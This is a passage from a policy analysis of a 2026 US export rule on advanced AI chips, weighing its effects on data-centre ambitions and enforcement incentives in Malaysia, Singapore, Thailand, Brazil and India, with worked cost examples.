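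Brazil's software industry association, ABES, made a similar complaint the day after BIS announced the rule, warning that the rule could raise costs and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage against American ones (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*).

There is a security case for the exclusion. It is easier for US authorities to demand records from an American parent company, fine it and prosecute its executives than to do the same to a Thai company. The exclusion also leaves the remote-access control in place, so an American cloud company still needs a licence if it rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. But BIS could have offered the same treatment to any local company that accepted audits and monthly reports. By making the exclusion depend on the parent's nationality, BIS gave American cloud companies much of the advantage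 abroad that Amazon and Microsoft had sought in the GAIN AI Act.

Some local businesses should gain too. A Malaysian landlord that leases a building to Microsoft can benefit from Microsoft's easier access, because the exclusion depends on who receives or uses the chips. Local companies that buy the chips themselves and rent out computing power are most at risk. A buyer country may therefore get the construction work and the rent while an American company owns the computing power.

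### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 and approved 117 projects, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Much of the industry is in Johor, which is next to Singapore and has more land and power to spare.

Singapore earns more from arranging sales than from using chips. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of its revenue, or about $23.5 billion, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent. Multinational companies often pay through Singapore for equipment they install elsewhere, so the gap is not evidence of smuggling. But it is hard to tell from a Singapore invoice where the chips went, and honest companies there face the same suspicion as dishonest ones.

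Both countries have also done business with Chinese tenants. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of data-centre capacity in ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, at 32 to 63 percent. The estimate is uncertain, and a China-linked data centre may not rent enough computing power to Chinese companies to need a licence. Still, even the low end is about a third of the region's capacity. An operator that depends on those tenants could lose far more than it would spend on better customer checks.

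Malaysia complains that Washington has asked it to police chip buyers it cannot identify. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the authorities lack proper records of who buys the chips. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that he had therefore asked the United States for a list. The request is reasonable, because Nvidia and BIS know the direct buyers and Malaysian police can visit their premises.

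Malaysia is responsible for part of the gap, however. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). It could also require importers to register the chips that arrive. Without a record of arrivals, officials cannot tell whether a chip without an export permit is still in Johor or has been smuggled out.

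The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government ordered data centres not to deal with Megaspeed or the six companies BIS listed with it. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also said he would enforce export laws to protect semiconductor trade with the United States worth 233 billion ringgit, but would not accept conditions that stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. The November rule restricts particular shipments and uses and does not ban such investment, so a Chinese company can still build a factory in Penang. Anwar's statement is therefore better read as a limit on what Malaysia would concede in later talks.

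On 6 December Anwar called the restrictions "quite worrying" and said they could affect tens of thousands of workers, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He wants a common ASEAN position and has begun working on one with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. If the countries negotiate separately, each can offer more checks than its neighbours to try to win their data centres. A common position would reduce the pressure to do this. It would also help enforcement if the countries shared import records, since a reseller can otherwise move a server from one country to the next.

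Singapore seems less interested than Malaysia in confronting Washington. It wants a way to give "trusted access" to its own companies and to legitimate foreign businesses there. A company in Singapore might welcome audits that a Malaysian operator with many Chinese tenants could not accept. This difference may make it hard to agree on a common position.

Thailand has less to lose so far, but it has large plans. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) describes projects worth 750 billion baht, more than $20 billion. It predicts that the limits on serving Chinese companies will affect these projects more than Thailand's direct exposure to the chip controls will. Developers can still change the design or intended customers of unbuilt data centres, which an operator in Johor with signed leases cannot easily do.

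### Brazil and India

Brazil wants more computing power without joining either side. The science ministry plans to spend about one billion reais on a public AI supercomputer, which may need thousands of advanced chips. A separate programme, Redata, offers incentives to companies that build data centres.

Queiroz points out that Brazil wants the supercomputer to reduce its dependence on foreign computing, but may need an American licence to equip it. The rule does not mention the project, and whether Brazil needs a licence will depend on which chips it chooses. For a buyer of this size, the November rule may be harsher than the one it replaced. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Brazilian university could have bought about 1,700 H200s a year without a licence.

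Brazil could buy Chinese chips for part of the machine, rent from American companies or design the system to use several kinds of chip. A mixed system would cost more to program, because software written for Nvidia's CUDA is hard to move to other chips. But it would make Brazil a little more independent, since the government could keep expanding the system if one supplier stopped selling.

India's size gives it a stronger position. Its public AI programme has offered researchers and start-ups subsidised use of about 38,000 chips. Not all of these are as fast as an H200, but if they were, they would have taken up three quarters of the basic limit that the Diffusion Rule set for India, a country of more than 1.4 billion people. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have each announced investments of well over $10 billion there, so India can get computing power both by buying chips and by hosting companies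 that already have them.

India avoided the November list. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on chip supply, and agreed with the United States to increase trade in AI chips and other data-centre goods. But it kept buying Russian oil for years despite American objections, so its cooperation on chips does not amount to general alignment. The United States wants India as a market and as a counterweight to China, so India can accept some commitments and refuse others.

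Joining Pax Silica may bring a buyer country meetings and goodwill, but it does not guarantee easy access to chips. Members still need a licence or an exemption to get them. The group's declaration states shared aims on the supply of minerals, chips and AI, but it is not a treaty and does not promise members a number of chips. Singapore was among the first to sign, in December 2025, and BIS put it on the list eleven months later.

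### A supplier that can change the terms

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to shut off its latest models worldwide for 18 days showed how quickly access can end. Because the order applied to foreigners in general, even countries with no record of chip diversion lost access.

That order concerned AI models, not chips. The difference matters, because a cut-off affects each kind of dependence at a different speed.

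| What the country relies on | First day of a cut-off | After several years |
|---|---|---|
| American models used over a network | Work stops | Users have moved to other models |
| Rented American cloud services | Work can stop | Users have moved, if they found other chips |
| American chips it owns | Work continues | Chips become outdated, with no new ones |
| Downloaded open-weight models on its own chips | Work continues | Models become outdated unless someone publishes new ones |

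A country that uses American cloud services to avoid a licence application runs a greater risk of sudden interruption than one that owns its chips. Owning the chips gives a country time to find another supplier, though less if its needs grow quickly.

Suppose a national health service would lose $200,000 for each day without its AI system. An 18-day interruption would cost it $3.6 million. If it expects a one in ten chance of such an interruption each year, it should pay up to $360,000 a year for a backup that would prevent the whole loss. An open-weight model running on older chips might be a good enough backup, even if it would be a poor first choice.

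The shutdown lasted only 18 days, so it is weak evidence that Washington would cut off a friendly country's chips for years. It also hurt Anthropic and its American customers, which gives the government a reason not to repeat it. But users did not know in June how long it would last, and other governments have to plan for the next order without knowing its length. That risk gives them a reason to buy some computing power elsewhere, even when American products are better.

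### The case for conditions

The American case for conditions is that Washington must get assurances before the chips are delivered, because afterwards it cannot switch them off and depends on the host government to police them. On this view, spreading AI safely requires conditions, and without them the United States would export fewer chips rather than sell them unconditionally.

The earlier model of a licence decision supports this up to a point. In the invented example with few substitutes, the harm of $18 million outweighed the benefits of $6 million. If inspections and customer checks cut the harm by three quarters, to $4.5 million, the government should approve the sale. The chipmaker and the buyer would both gain from these conditions, because the sale would be refused without them.

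The argument justifies only conditions that reduce harm, such as registries, inspections and limits on who may use the chips. It justifies a demand for investment in American data centres only to the extent that the investment gives the buyer more to lose, and it only partly supports an exclusion based on nationality. When the US government adds commercial demands to security ones, a buyer country cannot easily tell whether better safeguards would earn it better access.

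### When a buyer country will enforce the rules

A government has a material interest in policing chips when

value of access × reduction in the risk of losing it > cost of the checks + business lost

A hypothetical country's access to American chips is worth $2 billion a year. Checks would cost it $50 million a year and drive away $100 million of profitable but questionable business. The checks are worth this $150 million total if they lower the yearly risk of losing access by more than 7.5 percentage points ($150 million ÷ $2 billion).

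The UAE probably meets this condition. Its plans depend on many years of further deliveries, and a few large companies hold most of the chips. Washington approves exports in stages, so a scandal at G42 could endanger every later stage. Checks cost more in a country with hundreds of small resellers, and each reseller can leave others to deal with the damage it does to the country's reputation.

A government has reason not to enforce the rules when checks would lose it more business than continued access is worth. This could happen where Chinese tenants pay most of the rent, especially if Washington treats lawful Chinese investment as suspicious. It could also happen if the government expects the same treatment however strictly it enforces the rules. BIS has threatened further measures against countries that tolerate evasion, which makes doing nothing riskier, but nobody has identified a failure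 for Brazil to correct.

BIS could improve the incentive by publishing what a country must do to leave the list, and by speeding up its review of applications from countries that register imports and admit inspectors. It could also send Malaysia the names Johari asked for. Some names may be commercially sensitive, and a corrupt official could warn a suspect, so BIS might start with companies already under joint investigation. Malaysia would then have less excuse for inaction, and BIS could see whether Malaysian officers visit the companies' addresses.
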